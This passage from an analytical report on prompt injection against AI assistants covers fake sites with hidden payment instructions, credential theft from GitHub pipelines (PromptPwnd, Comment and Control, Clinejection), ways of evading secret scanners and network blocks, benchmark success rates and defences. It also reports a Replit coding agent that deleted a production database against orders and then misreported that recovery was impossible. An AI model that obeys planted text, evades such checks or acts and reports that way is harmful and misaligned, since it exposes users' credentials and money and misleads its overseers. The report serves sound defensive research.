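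The first used a fake documentation site for a piece of programming software. The attackers filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly when someone looked for help with an installation problem. In text invisible to human visitors, they told AI assistants that they could fix the error by buying a $3 developer licence. The site accepted cards or cryptocurrency and showed the same payment options to human programmers, so the attackers were trying to cheat people as well.

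Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories, each of which led to a similar site. According to SC Media, other sites in the group asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market research.

The second campaign used a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for assistants to treat it as the official one, but no request for a payment. An assistant that followed the instructions might later have sent its user there to log in.

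Zscaler then built its own assistant with a web browser and a payment tool and tried it with 26 models. Four of them paid on the payment site: two versions of Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models accepted the fake DeBank site as legitimate, each under different conditions, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site's address. The payment tests used no real money. Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to see the worst that could happen, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that needs a person's approval before it pays.

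Confirmed losses are harder to find, and Zscaler's report identifies no assistant that paid outside the laboratory. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier frauds. Zscaler writes that the tests show "measurable real-world impact", but that is true only of the websites.

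OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, a later entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. It cites Zscaler's work as its basis, but that work shows only an attempt. The entry carries a label saying that an AI system generated the text. Anyone who counts incidents from that database would record the attempt as a theft.

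If an assistant does pay, its owner may not notice, because a $3 charge for a developer licence looks like a normal business expense. A daily limit of $1,000 would allow 333 such charges.

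## Code repositories and release pipelines

Public software projects, like CRMs, take in text from strangers. Anyone with a free GitHub account can report a bug by opening an issue, a page with a title and a description. Popular projects receive more issues than their maintainers can handle, and some now use a coding assistant to sort them. The assistant often works inside the system that builds and publishes the project's software, so an attacker who misleads it may be able to alter a program that thousands of people install.

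### What a pipeline does and what it holds

A repository stores a program's code and the history of its changes. When the code changes, a CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline automatically tests it, turns it into an installable package and publishes the package.

In GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, a project has one or more workflows, which are files that list jobs and the events that start them. The event might be a new issue, a comment, a proposed code change, a set time of day or a maintainer's click. GitHub then runs the jobs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine (Microsoft, 2026).

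GitHub gives the runner a token for the repository, and the workflow may add cloud credentials, keys for paid services and the tokens that publish new releases. All of these stay the same whoever starts the run, as with the HR helper's service account. Workflows often pass them to programs as environment variables, named values that a running program can look up.

Who can start a run depends on the event that triggers it. Adding code to the project requires write access, but anyone can open an issue on a public repository. Letting outsiders start runs does little harm in an ordinary pipeline, because the workflow's code determines in advance what will happen. For example, a workflow that labels every new issue "unsorted" does so whatever the title contains.

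If the workflow passes the issue to an assistant, the stranger's text can influence what the assistant does on a machine that holds the project's credentials. Opening the issue starts the run, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee. A public project's workflow files are also public, so the attacker can see which tools and secrets the assistant has before writing the issue. If the assistant can post comments, the attacker can collect stolen data by reading them.

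### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, the security company Aikido gave the name PromptPwnd to pipelines that paste text from issues or code changes into a model's input and give the model tools and access to powerful tokens (Daelman, *PromptPwnd*). Aikido found the pattern in workflows that used assistants from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, or a GitHub service for calling models. It said at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. But it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows, and outsiders could not have started some of them.

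Its detailed example is Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, a command-line coding assistant that Google used to sort issues there. The workflow gave the assistant a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a repository token with write access, but only four simple tools, which let it print text and view, edit and comment on issues.

Aikido's researchers copied the project to a private repository with test credentials and submitted an issue with instructions in its description. The model followed the instructions and wrote two of the credentials into the issue. In the real repository, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the problem within four days of Aikido's report.

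As a standard precaution, Google's workflow stored the issue's title and description in environment variables, which stops the runner from executing them as commands. Like a parameterised query, this did not protect against prompt injection, because the model still read the text.

This demonstration supports the claim that permitted actions cause much of the damage. The assistant was allowed to edit issues, and nothing checked whether the new description contained a secret. Aikido has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells software that scans for such workflows, but Google's quick fix is good evidence that the danger was real.

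By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding assistants run in a pipeline only when triggered by someone with write access, which offers some protection. Maintainers can switch this restriction off, and they have a strong reason to do so if they want the assistant to help with bug reports from strangers. When Aikido tested Anthropic's assistant with the restriction off, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged repository token. OpenAI's Codex was vulnerable only if maintainers had also weakened a second setting.

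### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three assistants, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he called the method "Comment and Control", a pun on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hacked computers. Guan did not need such a server because he could both post instructions and collect the stolen credentials on GitHub.

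ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account of the three tests.

| Assistant | Where Guan planted the text | Where the credentials appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a proposed code change | A comment presenting them as a "security finding" |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | A public comment |
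| GitHub Copilot Agent | A part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display | A file in a code change the assistant proposed |

The Copilot test is the most informative because GitHub had added three protections outside the model. It removed secrets from the environment in which the assistant ran commands, scanned the assistant's code changes for credentials, and blocked network traffic to unapproved sites. Guan got past all three. Other programs on the same machine still held the secrets, and the assistant's commands could inspect those programs. The scanner looked for familiar patterns, which disappeared when the assistant encoded the data. The network block didn't help because GitHub was an approved site, and the assistant sent the data out in an ordinary code change.

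The Copilot attack also required someone at the project to assign the issue to Copilot, and that person would have seen only a harmless-looking request. The attacks on Claude and Gemini needed no action from the victim.

Anthropic rated its problem 9.4 out of 10 and said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the command Guan had used and added warnings to its documentation, but Guan points out that other commands can retrieve the same information. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot report as a known issue. It later called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it.

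All three were demonstrations, and their success depends on how a project sets up its pipeline. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from a workflow when the proposed change comes from an outsider's own copy of the repository. This default applies only to proposed changes, not to issues, and some projects override it.

### Clinejection: from a bug report to a release

In February 2026, someone used credentials stolen from a pipeline of this kind to attack Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installations. Developers can add Cline to their code editor as an extension or install a command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages.

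On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and answered new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and Claude could run commands on the machine running it. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of these events, Rizwan (2026) concedes that this was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run any command.

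The security researcher Adnan Khan found the problem later that month. He explains in *Clinejection* that the workflow pasted the issue's title directly into Claude's input. Using his own API key, he tested a title disguised as a technical notice on a copy of the repository. In every attempt, Claude followed the title's instructions and installed a package Khan had chosen. Installing a package can run code that the model never sees, so an attacker would have been able to run their own program on the runner without persuading the model to do anything else.

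By itself, the prompt injection would have done limited damage, because the workflow could read the project's code but not change it, and the main secret it exposed was an Anthropic API key. The tokens for publishing Cline were in a different workflow, which released a test version every night (Willison, 2026).

The two workflows shared a cache, which stores downloaded code libraries so that each run doesn't have to fetch them again. GitHub lets any workflow on a project's main branch write to this cache. A program cannot overwrite a saved library, but GitHub deletes old entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker on the runner could therefore fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine libraries, then save altered ones under the same names. The nightly release would load the altered libraries, and their code could copy the publishing tokens. This technique, called cache poisoning,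 is older than AI assistants. It became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting excess entries immediately instead of once a day.

The tokens for Cline's nightly releases could also publish its ordinary releases, which most people install. npm ties tokens to a package, while the marketplaces for editor extensions tie them to a publisher, and Cline used the same package and publisher for both kinds of release.

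| Step | What made it possible | Type of step |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | Anyone on GitHub may do this | Permitted action |
| Claude follows the title and runs a command | The workflow gave it that tool | Prompt injection, using permitted actions |
| The attacker's code replaces saved libraries | Both workflows share one cache | Cache poisoning |
| The nightly release loads the altered libraries | It trusts whatever is in the cache | Cache poisoning |
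| The code copies the publishing tokens | The nightly workflow holds them | Credential theft |
| A stolen token still works after the repair | Cline deleted the wrong one | Credential handling error |

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. He got no useful reply and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but for npm it deleted the wrong token. Staff checked an npm management page that showed no active tokens and did not list the exposed one.

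On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working credentials for Cline. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token.

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes from the previous version were the version number and an added instruction that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the editor extensions were unaffected.

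The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the altered package, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Rizwan says that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that nobody stole user data. The harm was small mainly because the attacker chose to install OpenClaw, when the same instruction could have installed a program that stole passwords.

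### How sure the link to prompt injection is

The attacker certainly stole the token, but how they got in is less certain. Khan noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had written and published. He calls the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious entry point but says it is unclear whether the attacker used it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token.

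*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, is more definite, concluding that the attacker found Khan's test before he published his findings and then used the same injection to steal the credentials. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the injection "reportedly" happened, which seems about the right level of confidence. The workflow was open to anyone when the strange failures occurred, and none of these accounts proposes another way in.

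If the attacker did use it, the case only partly supports the claim about permitted actions. With separate caches, the injection would probably have exposed only Cline's API key. If staff had deleted the right token, the release of 17 February would have failed, although the attacker might already have had working tokens for more than a week. The assistant contributed by making the pipeline easy to enter. Khan notes that attackers previously had to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or exploit a badly built workflow.

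### Flaws in Anthropic's GitHub Action

Cline had chosen to let anyone start its assistant, which used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software for running Claude in GitHub pipelines. By default, only people with write access can trigger Claude Code Action, but RyotaK (2026) of GMO Flatt Security shows in *Poisoning Claude Code* that this check could be bypassed.

The check accepted any GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub, regardless of the app's permissions. Anyone can create such an app and use it to open issues on public repositories. In one of the product's two modes, the app could start a run that its owner could not have started himself. An attacker had to exploit this conventional software flaw before his text could reach Claude.

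In RyotaK's demonstration, Claude mistook part of a GitHub issue for an error message, read the runner's environment variables and wrote them into the issue. An attacker could exchange some of those values for a token that can change the repository's code. Anthropic's repository for the Claude Code Action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the Action. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* says thousands of other projects use the Action.

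RyotaK reported the faulty check on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. He also found that an example workflow from Anthropic, which many projects had copied, let anyone trigger the assistant. The documentation warned that this setting was risky but suggested it could be acceptable for workflows with very few permissions, such as those that only label issues.

Permission to edit issues was enough for a more elaborate attack. The attacker could trick the sorting assistant into revealing its token, then wait for a maintainer to write an issue asking Claude for help. He could then use the token to edit the issue before Claude read it, so Claude would receive his text under the maintainer's name. Anthropic now ignores text edited after the run has started. It has also closed several routes for leaking data, and RyotaK says version 1.0.94 contains the fixes.

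Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a related flaw. A collaborator who could sort issues but not change code could wait for a maintainer to authorise a run, then add text to it. In both cases the software checked who had started the run, but not whether everything Claude later read came from someone with the same rights.

In June 2026, Microsoft published another flaw in the same product. Anthropic could already remove secrets from the environment where Claude ran commands, but Claude's file-reading tool worked outside that protected environment and could open a system file containing the secrets. Microsoft's researchers planted text that described the task as a compliance review, and Claude revealed its Anthropic API key. They had Claude leave out the recognisable start of the key, so GitHub's scanner didn't detect it.

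This was a laboratory test. A real attack would have required a workflow that processed the attacker's text and gave the assistant a way to send out the result, such as a comment or a web request. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to the file on 5 May, in Claude Code 2.1.128. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells a competing assistant, but Anthropic's fix supports Microsoft's account.

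Microsoft began this research after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories. In one, on a copy of a major documentation project, someone disguised an attack as a request for diagnostic features. The assistant added invisible code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions if anyone had merged the change and published the page. Microsoft believes the person was testing which attacks work. The assistant used only the tools it had permission to use. The remaining safeguard was a maintainer's review, which projects that merge changes automatically don't have.

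RyotaK advises against letting untrusted users trigger Claude Code Action, even with few permissions. He says he has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

### The August 2026 findings

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He tested them in the vendors' own repositories. According to Arent's notes on the talk, Meged chose those repositories because nobody could claim that the companies didn't know how the products worked. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that the assistants were running in their default configurations.

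Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, gives the results and the vendors' responses.

| Assistant | What Meged demonstrated | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An issue led to code running on the runner and the theft of GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Several patches and an entry in the public register of flaws, CVE-2026-54316 |
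| Gemini CLI | An attacker could get around limits on commands and steal credentials | A severity score of 10 out of 10 and stricter rules on what unattended runs trust |
| Codex | Planted instructions persisted from one stage of a workflow to the next | Separate stages in OpenAI's repository and a warning in the documentation |

The Claude Code fixes took several attempts. SC Media reports that a later flaw let data leak in requests to an attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

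The Codex attack used AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding assistants. One stage of the workflow could write to the file, and the next stage followed the instructions in it. An attacker who misled the assistant once could therefore keep influencing it without planting more text. OpenAI's fix protects its own repository, but Underhill warns that companies with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

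Meged's team blames the host programs more than the models, because those programs wrongly treated some files and commands as safe. The team's results therefore count partly against the claim about permitted actions. The Claude Code and Gemini CLI attacks started with an issue that anyone could file, but then exploited faults that the vendors could patch. The Codex attack is closer to a pure case of permitted actions, since a coding assistant normally has to write files.

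### How one release reaches many customers

An attacker who tricks a CRM assistant can take one company's records, up to the limit set by its tools. An altered software release can reach every customer who installs it. If people download a package *d* times an hour and the altered version stays up for *t* hours, the number of downloads is

*N* = *d* × *t*

About 4,000 people or programs downloaded the altered Cline package in eight hours. The added program was easy to find because it was a separate, well-known package. An attacker who hid a few lines in Cline's own code might have gone undetected for a week, which would have led to about 84,000 downloads at the same rate.

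Cline's editor extensions could have spread an attack much faster. Many editors update extensions automatically, so existing users would have received an altered version without choosing to. Khan warned that the same cache poisoning exposed the tokens for publishing these extensions. Cline successfully replaced those tokens on 9 February and later found no unauthorised versions of the extensions.

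One altered package can also lead to others. Software installed on a developer's computer usually runs with the developer's permissions and can often read credentials for other projects. If one in 100 of the 4,000 downloads had exposed a publishing token for a different package, the attacker could have tampered with 40 more packages. Shai-Hulud, malicious software that infected npm packages in 2025, spread by stealing secrets in this way. Daelman traces the start of its second wave to credentials stolen from faulty GitHub workflows, so this kind of spread doesn't require an AI assistant.

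Customers are unlikely to spot such a release because it comes from the genuine publisher's account. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each new version carries a cryptographic record of the code and workflow run that produced it. Customers who check the record can reject a package published with a stolen token. The record would not show that an attacker had altered the libraries inside a genuine run, so Cline also removed the cache from its release workflows.

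### Deleted data without an attacker

Coding assistants have also caused serious damage with no attacker involved. Huang's *Coding Agent Security* lists deleted databases among the incidents of 2025 and 2026. The best-known case happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with the coding assistant from Replit, an online programming service.

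Lemkin had told the assistant to make no more changes, but it deleted the application's production database, which held real records. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database, but he recovered the data. Lemkin described the episode publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from production ones.

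The assistant's login let it delete live data without approval. Lemkin's order, like a rule in a system prompt, did not take away that ability. A filter for prompt injections would have found nothing, because nobody had injected any instructions, but an attacker who had done so could have used the same permission.

The damage was also easier to contain than the damage from a bad release. Lemkin learned of the deletion quickly, and it affected one application, whose data he could restore. Cline could withdraw its altered package from npm, but it had to ask users who had already installed the package to remove OpenClaw themselves.

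## How often injections succeed

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often, because researchers rarely publish their failed attempts. To estimate its own risk, a company needs tests that run many attacks and count the successes. Published success rates for models released in 2026 range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the attacker and the task as well as the model.

### How a test works

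A tester gives the assistant a legitimate task, plants an instruction in something it will read, and defines a forbidden outcome. For example, the task might be to pay an invoice from an account at a simulated bank, where the invoice contains an instruction to send money to someone else. After each run, a program searches the bank's records for that payment. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the program detects the forbidden outcome.

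AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024, became the most widely used test of this kind. Its 97 tasks include handling email in a simulated workplace and managing a bank account. As TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, explains in its newsletter, AgentDojo also measures how many tasks the assistant completes with and without an attack. Otherwise an assistant that refused to do anything would get a perfect score.

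The standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark now rarely work on models trained to resist them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an average success rate below 0.5% on two small models that researchers had retrained this way. The leading commercial models are harder to compare. VentureBeat examined what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish about injection and found that only Meta used AgentDojo.

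The same study tested two published attack programs on Qwen3-4B, a small model without special training. One succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and the other on 33.39%. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a low one may only mean that the attacker was weak.

### FrontierBreach

In November 2026, PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security, published *FrontierBreach*, a test of much larger models. It uses office tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work from real occupations. In one, the assistant has to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor's software adds planted text based on attacks that the company's researchers have found. The forbidden outcomes include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

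PromptArmor ran each test case five times. Across the original 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. The company later added Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the lowest attack success rate on the leaderboard.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
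| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

A company can learn little about its own assistant from the average, because the rates vary so widely. Changing models can make a large difference, as the gap between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7 shows. The order at the top is less certain, because the intervals for the two Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra overlap.

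The design limits what these figures can show. This version draws only on GDPval, so it doesn't cover every kind of office work, and software generated the attacks. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts, and other settings might give different results. In a Cisco study of typed attacks spread over several messages, turning on reasoning cut the success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

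PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in reporting high injection success rates. It advertises its rates against leading models as an advantage over other benchmarks, and its potential customers are companies that worry about injection.

### What the developers report

AI developers publish their own test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are far lower than PromptArmor's. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The benchmark contains 1,130 distinct attacks across 28 scenarios in which assistants write code, call tools or operate a computer's screen.

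| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierBreach | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% | not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no added safeguards | 3.7% | not reported |
| Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards | 0% | not reported |

Claude Opus 5 was much harder to mislead than GPT-5.6 Sol on both benchmarks, which makes that ranking more credible than either company's word alone. But the success rate of injections against Opus 5 was 50 times higher on FrontierBreach than for a single attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark, probably because the attacks and tasks differ.

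In the browser test, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with safeguards outside the model turned on. One program looked for injections in what Claude read, and another reviewed risky actions before they ran. If the scenarios are independent, a true success rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes by chance.

Other developers disclose less than Anthropic about injections. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) covers four kinds of use and shows how some injection success rates rise with repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gives one score against known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and other services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

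Outsiders often can't check vendors' claims about their safeguards. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports that independent researchers reviewed 100 products and found that 83% of claimed defences lacked independent verification.

### A hundred attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

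*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Gemini 4 Carbon, *p* is 0.024, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰, or about 91%. On this assumption, even the most resistant model on the leaderboard would probably fail against an attacker who kept trying.

Real injection attempts aren't independent of each other. VentureBeat reports the results of repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, by Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, in coding tasks.

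| Attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The measured rate rose more slowly because some tasks were harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy tasks succeeded within the first few attempts, so further attempts went mostly to the hard ones. In tests where the same model used extended reasoning and operated a computer through its screen, Shade still had no success after 200 attempts.

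FrontierBreach's percentages may hide the same pattern. They are consistent with 210 runs per model, or 42 cases with five runs each, so Carbon's 2.4% would be five successful attacks. Those could be five cases in which the attack succeeded once, or one case in which it succeeded every time. If it was one case, an attacker who used it would succeed on the first try, while repeating any of the other 41 might never work. The published confidence interval is about as wide as 210 independent runs would give, but runs of the same case are unlikely to be independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

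The outcomes of different attacks are also related because attackers repeat themselves. The more successful of the two attack-writing programs tested on Qwen3-4B produced 7,132 working attacks, but the researchers say that such programs tend to reuse one trick in different words. A model that resists the trick once will probably resist many rewordings of it. Similarly, a text that works on one company's assistant may work on every company that uses the same product, so successes could come in clusters.

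Skilled attackers can also improve their chances by learning from each failure. Against the retrained small models, attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks the researchers chose as known weak spots. Cisco found a similar effect with typed attacks on 15 commercial models. Against GPT-5.4, single messages succeeded 2.7% of the time and longer conversations 24.7%. However, three Amazon models resisted longer conversations better than single messages, so a model's single-message rate doesn't reliably predict how well it resists persistent attackers.

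Cisco's attackers typed directly to the model. Attacks planted in text the model reads may succeed more often. In an earlier competition, now mostly of historical interest, these indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks, according to The Decoder.

People also keep finding new attacks when they have a reason to try. Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the model carry out a harmful action and conceal it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, and successes continued at a roughly constant rate until the end.

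### Why a benchmark rate is not a field rate

In a benchmark, the tester makes sure that the assistant reads the planted text and has the tools to obey it. Outside, the text may go unread, or a check may stop the action. The chance that one planted text causes harm is roughly

*h* = *a* × *s* × *b*

where *a* is the chance that the assistant reads the text, *s* is the chance that it then attempts the forbidden action, and *b* is the chance that the login and any outside checks allow the action. Suppose a company's assistant reads one planted email in ten, follows it 2.4% of the time, and meets no effective check in half of those cases. Then *h* is 0.12%, and 100 independent emails give about an 11% chance of harm, compared with 91% in the earlier calculation.

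These factors differ greatly between systems. Chang and colleagues found that plain planted instructions never reached the top five search results, which would make *a* close to zero. But an assistant that processes every new sales lead will read any instructions planted in those leads. *s* can also mean different things. In Zhang's customer-service tests, it covers only agreeing to a request.

Injections can also succeed more often in the field than in benchmarks. Benchmark attacks are often fixed in advance, while a criminal can study one company's assistant and adapt. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may also store planted text and act on it weeks later, but Chu surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting across sessions.

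No public data gives a reliable rate of how often injections succeed in real use. Calculating one would require a count of all the planted texts that assistants read, including those that had no effect, and companies don't publish that count.

### Injections on the public web

Researchers can at least count the injections on public websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 copy of the public web. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or about one host in 87,000. They found more using two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387.

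Few of these injections resemble attacks on a company's assistant. Website operators themselves had written 80.6% of the injections in the web copy, often to interfere with AI programs that collect their content. The most common kind is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are meant to expose automated visitors or improve someone's reputation. Ordinary users had posted only 1.8%, in places such as forum comments. These are the closest match to an outsider planting text in someone else's system.

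The researchers also tested whether the injections worked when a model summarised a page. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, smaller models given the page as plain text followed the injections most often, at a rate of 8%. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

The search relied on 3,963 known phrases, so it would miss an attack written as an ordinary business message. It also covered only the public web. Mailboxes, support tickets and CRM records are more useful places to attack a company, and outsiders can't scan them.

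Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched a similar archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The security company Forcepoint found live examples designed to obtain secret keys or money, or to delete files. One contained complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspects that the attackers share tools.

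Unit 42 found an injection on a scam page, where hidden text was meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. The scammers wanted to reach human victims, which doesn't require the system to have access to anyone's data.

### Criminal tools

Criminals have also begun to sell software for writing injections. *Notes from Underground*, a report by the security company Proofpoint (July 2026), describes tools that generate malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Prices start at about $150 a month. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant could read the malicious text without any action by the employee.

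Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that some would work. For example, one PDF has the instruction in a part of the file that an assistant may never process. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, notes that Proofpoint had not established that the techniques were widely used.

Mentions of AI agents, indirect injection and MCP on 16 criminal forums rose by 67% from February to August 2026, according to research by the security company Bitsight reported in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). That figure combines three subjects, and criminals may mention AI agents because they use them for their own work. Forum mentions are also a poor measure of attacks, since mentions of ransomware fell by 49% over the same period partly because of police takedowns and moves to closed channels.

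Criminals are also distributing malicious "skills", add-ons that extend what an assistant can do. The security company ESET blocked about 600 at the start of 2026 and more than 3,000 by the middle of the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that some override the user's instructions. But a user has to install a skill, so this attack is more like ordinary malicious software than a planted email.

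### Many demonstrations, few confirmed attacks

Researchers have publicly demonstrated at least twenty attacks on assistants from companies including Microsoft, Salesforce, Google and ServiceNow. Far fewer cases of real harm are known. Attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through Meta's assistant, but a missing address check is enough to explain the takeovers without injection. In the Cline case, the attacker most likely got in through injection, though nobody has confirmed it. As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of planted text causing a company's assistant to give its customer or employee records to a criminal.

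SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored column, likewise describes the threat as "still mostly theory", meaning that the best-known examples come from researchers. Proofpoint plausibly suggests that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Unlike a phishing email, which can work at almost any company, an injection has to suit the assistant that reads it.

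Some attacks have probably gone unnoticed, because an injected assistant uses valid logins and the stolen data can leave through the vendor's servers, as in ReLeak and ShadowLeak. One invitation generated by the tool Proofpoint examined includes an instruction for the assistant to delete the planted text afterwards. In the security vendor Straiker's tests of office assistants, 91% of successful attacks ended in silent data theft, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Straiker Report Highlights Security Risks Across Enterprise AI Agents*. These tests show that silent theft is feasible, but not that criminals are doing it.

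Investigators may also misclassify an attack, for instance by blaming the employee whose login the assistant used or assuming that someone stole her password.

Large data thefts usually become known when the thief sells the data or demands a ransom. Injection has been demonstrated publicly for several years, yet no large theft using it is known, which is fairly good evidence that criminals do not yet commonly use it for bulk theft. This is weak evidence about small thefts, such as a spy taking one contract or a fraudster taking one employee's file, because they are more likely to stay secret.

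## Defences that limit the damage

Some defences against prompt injection make the model less likely to follow planted text, which lowers the success rates that benchmarks measure. Others shrink *R*, the set of actions an injected instruction can reach, on the assumption that the model will follow one sooner or later. The difference matters most against an attacker who keeps trying. A filter that stops 99% of planted emails will probably miss some if the attacker sends a thousand. But if the assistant has no means of sending email outside the company, repeated attempts won't make it do so.

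### Training a model to resist

StruQ, a training method that resembles parameterised queries, separates the instruction slot from the data slot with reserved markers. The host program deletes those markers from any outside text so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. StruQ then trains the model on examples with a stray command in the data slot and a correct answer that ignores it. SecAlign gives each example two answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the stray command, and trains the model to prefer the first.

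Wen and colleagues also describe methods that need no retraining. "Spotlighting" marks or encodes untrusted text to distinguish it from the operator's instructions. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially computed tokens to the start of the input, which draw the model's attention towards the user's request.

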